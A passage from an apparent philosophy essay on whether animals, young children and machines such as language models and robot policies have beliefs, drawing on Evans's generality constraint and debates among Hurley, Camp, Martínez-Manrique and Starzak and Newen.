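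This makes it difficult to credit the rat with a single belief that the sugar is nasty. Under Whyte's definition R, that belief should combine with whatever the rat wants, but for a while it affects only one of the two actions. After the second taste it affects both, so the rat's use of what it knows is limited but can widen.

People have islands too. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over only D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Hurley reports that 90 to 95 per cent of people get this wrong, including people with training in logic. They do much better when the rule sets a requirement for taking a benefit, as in "if you take a cake, you must pay".

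Hurley's explanation is that people have a general ability to reason about such rules but don't always exercise it, and that what they say gives us independent evidence of the ability. This is reasonable, because most people understand why the 7 matters once they hear the explanation. But then we should also credit a language model with a general ability if it fails a question at first but answers it, and others like it, correctly once somebody has explained the principle.

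Hurley requires that an agent be able to make mistakes as well as respond flexibly. A thermostat has some flexibility, because it can respond to the same target in different ways as the room changes. But if it heats the room to the wrong temperature, nothing about the thermostat determines whether it has failed to reach one target or succeeded in reaching another. Hurley thinks that a more complicated control system can make mistakes if it also has a function, which animals get from evolution.

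Training might give a machine a function in a similar way. But unless we can say whether the CoinRun agent's function was to reach the coin or the end of the level, we can't say whether it made a mistake when it ran past the coin.

Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that many possibilities lie between a creature of habit and a full thinker, but he doubts that everyday psychological notions are the right tools for mapping them. He may be right that scientists would learn more by recording what an animal can do with each piece of information than by asking whether it acts intentionally. But success semantics is a theory of belief, so its defenders can't abandon the everyday notion of belief so easily.

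### Degrees of concepts, or different kinds?

Evans himself called the generality constraint an ideal to which our actual thinking only approximately conforms. Camp uses this remark to support her three grades of concept. She says a chimpanzee would never have most of the thoughts the constraint covers, because they are "utterly useless for solving any problems that it actually confronts". People come closer to the ideal because curiosity and imagination give them a use for strange combinations, but even they are unlikely ever to think the most absurd ones.

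Martínez-Manrique objects that Camp confuses what a thinker can combine with what it does combine. If a person can think that Caesar is prime, the constraint doesn't require that she ever do so. This is a good objection, but it also applies to chimpanzees. That a thought would be useless to a chimpanzee doesn't show that the chimpanzee couldn't have it. To show that it couldn't, we need a situation in which the thought would be useful and the chimpanzee still fails to form it.

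Martínez-Manrique proposes that there are two kinds of concept, one that combines freely, as words do, and one with a more limited systematicity. On this view, animals have only the limited kind and people have both, which would fit theories that divide human thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one.

To make room for the limited kind, he reads the generality constraint as a rule for attributing beliefs. If we say that a creature believes that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G*, we must allow that we could also credit it with the belief that *a* is *G*. This rule doesn't settle whether the creature's brain contains matching parts. A jay, for instance, may represent food and represent a place without having a structured representation of the food as being in that place. Its behaviour can still justify saying that it believes there is food there.

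It is hard to see how this could work for the jays that hid two foods. A bird that hid worms on the left and peanuts on the right has to represent which food is on which side. If it only represented worms, peanuts, left and right, it would be in the same state as a bird that had hidden them the other way round. Something in its brain must connect each food with its place, though the connection needn't have the structure of a sentence.

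He also argues that animals can't have symbol systems of the kind Fodor described, because such systems would automatically give them full systematicity. But a symbol system can have a restrictive grammar, as Grzankowski's example of a mental language shows. He suggests that distributed representations might underlie the limited kind of concept, but Smolensky's distributed patterns recombine as freely as symbols do. So even if there are two kinds of concept, we can't tell which kind an animal or machine has just by checking whether its representations are distributed.

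### Criteria that don't start from language

Starzak and Newen also make belief a matter of degree, but they start from what beliefs do for an animal. They propose three criteria:

- The creature has states that carry information without being tied to one motive or response, and these states can combine with each other and with different goals.
- The states have some structure, typically with elements that stand for objects, properties or substances.
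- The creature is sensitive to new information, can group it with what it already knows about the same thing, and revises its states in response.

The piping plover shows why learning alone is not enough for belief. When a predator walks towards its nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but it responds in the same way to anything it counts as a predator in this situation. Its information about who is dangerous therefore seems to have only one use, like the information in Evans's rat. An animal can also use information more flexibly in one area than in another. Vervet monkeys' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are closely tied to particular ways of escaping, whereas what they know about each other's relationships can guide many different actions.

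Starzak and Newen use Alex, Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot, as their example of structure. Alex could classify an object by five colours, four shapes and three materials. That makes twelve abilities and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible descriptions, such as "red, round and wooden". Rats in an eight-arm maze can learn that ordinary food in one arm in the morning means chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen credit the rats with believing this because the animals can recombine information about foods, places and times when the arrangement changes.

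These criteria work fairly well for machines. The robot policy SmolVLA could reach for the right object in familiar places but failed with every new pairing of object and place, so its information was almost as tied to one use as the plover's. The agent that learned about mass revises its labels after each reward, but each label is used for only two predictions. Language models do much better on the first two criteria. They also revise what they say when given new evidence, though they may lose the revision when the conversation ends. That loss shouldn't disqualify them by itself, since a person with severe amnesia can have the same problem and still have beliefs.

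Starzak and Newen add that we implicitly adjust belief reports to the kind of creature we are talking about. A three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow may paint a picture for him without being able to say what an uncle is. The adjustment is harmless here because we can say what the belief leads the child to do, which is prepare for a particular person at a particular time. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold "for a thermostat" would be an empty excuse. Beliefs can differ in richness, but the minimum requirements for having one must be the same for every creature and machine.

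### What does "only approximates belief" mean?

Someone who says that an animal or a machine only approximates belief could mean any of four things, and all of them have human examples:

| Meaning | Animal or machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| It can form only a limited range of combinations | A bee that relates food to places but perhaps never relates colours to the hive | Somebody who compares two jars at a glance |
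| It can form the combinations but does so unreliably | A language model that sometimes misses an easy question | Somebody who says "left" and means "right" |
| It learned each combination separately | The list robot | A child who has memorised the times tables |
| Talk of its beliefs is merely useful to an observer | A digger wasp that "believes" its tower is high enough | Somebody who blinks at a puff of air and "believes" something will hit her eye |

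A single test score makes it easy to confuse a limited range with unreliability. Suppose two thinkers each get 90 of 100 combinations right, but one makes random slips and the other always fails on the same ten. If we test every combination twice, the first should fail both times on only about one combination (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), while the second will fail both times on its usual ten. The first thinker has all the abilities but sometimes misuses them, whereas the second lacks some thoughts.

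A limited range counts against calling a state a belief when the range is so narrow that the state has only one use, as with the plover. It counts much less when the state has many uses within its range. According to Martínez-Manrique, the philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that even human language is not systematic. Gaps in English are easy to find. We say "the tired child" but not "the asleep child", and "Mary is likely to win" but not "Mary is probable to win".

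These gaps don't necessarily show that people's thoughts are unsystematic too. I can't grammatically say "Mary is probable to win," but I can think that she will probably win, so the gap is in the grammar and not in my thinking. Brian McLaughlin similarly replied to Johnson that what needs explaining is the lawful pattern among people's thoughts. Johnson's doubts weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from language to thought, because the pattern in language is less regular than they supposed. But his doubts don't provide an example of a thought that people can't have.

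The number estimates are better evidence of a human limit, at least within one of the systems we think with. We can usually get around it by counting, and a chimpanzee may sometimes do something similar with numerals. In another experiment that Hurley describes, chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could match pairs of objects by whether they were the same or different, without explicit training on that task. Chimpanzees without the tokens had needed persistent training to show any sign of this ability. So what a thinker can combine may depend on the tools it has, and we should be careful about treating a limit as permanent.

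Unreliability counts against belief only when it is severe, as when a model changes its answer at random each time we ask. People can believe something and still slip occasionally, and the same should hold for machines. The pigeon that is right 60 per cent of the time about 38 and 40 is close to the limit, though I see no principled way to say exactly where that is.

A thinker that learns each combination separately lacks the shared abilities that Evans had in mind, which counts against its having concepts but doesn't clearly count against its having beliefs. A child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six believes it, even if she can't work out seventeen eights. We would say that she doesn't yet understand multiplication. Similarly, we could say that the list robot believes that box A is hot but doesn't have a general concept of heat.

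Talk of beliefs can be useful without being literally true. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and Carruthers notes that this works even for rigidly programmed behaviour. We can predict a digger wasp's behaviour by saying that she wants to protect her eggs and believes the tower is high enough. The prediction fails when experimenters bury the tower and she keeps building the bell. If a state acts like a belief only in the situations where we usually observe it, calling it a belief is just a convenient way of speaking.

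Carruthers holds that a creature has beliefs and desires only if they are separate states inside it, with structures that affect how they interact, so good predictions of its behaviour are not enough. Hurley disagrees, saying an animal could be rational even if its brain turned out to be an "inscrutable bowl of spaghetti". Hurley's view is more plausible about belief, because we credit people with beliefs without knowing how their brains are organised. But we still need evidence about what the creature would do in unfamiliar situations, and looking inside it is one way to get that evidence. This may be the best way for machines, because training can cover so many ordinary cases that unfamiliar ones are hard to find.

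### Are we using the same standard?

People, animals and machines rarely take the same tests. If a person gives the wrong answer, we can explain the question and ask again. We can't do this with a baboon, so we may conclude that it lacks an ability when it only misunderstood the task. We can explain the question to a language model, but the answer may have been in its training data, so a correct response may reflect memory rather than ability. These are good reasons to use different experiments, but not to require more of one thinker than of another.

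We should ask whether an animal or machine forms a sensible new combination of concepts without separate training on it, when it has a reason to and can perceive the things involved. If it fails, we should test whether help in a form it can use makes a difference.

Young children make a mistake similar to the one Sheba made with the sweets. In a 1991 study by the psychologist James Russell and colleagues, a child could see which of two boxes contained chocolate. If she pointed to that box, the experimenter got the chocolate, so she had to point to the empty box to get it herself. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate throughout the test. In a later study, three-year-olds did better when they used an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, much as Sheba did better with numerals. Nobody concludes that the children had no beliefs about where the chocolate was, and by the same standard,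 Sheba's failure is no reason to deny that she had beliefs about the sweets.
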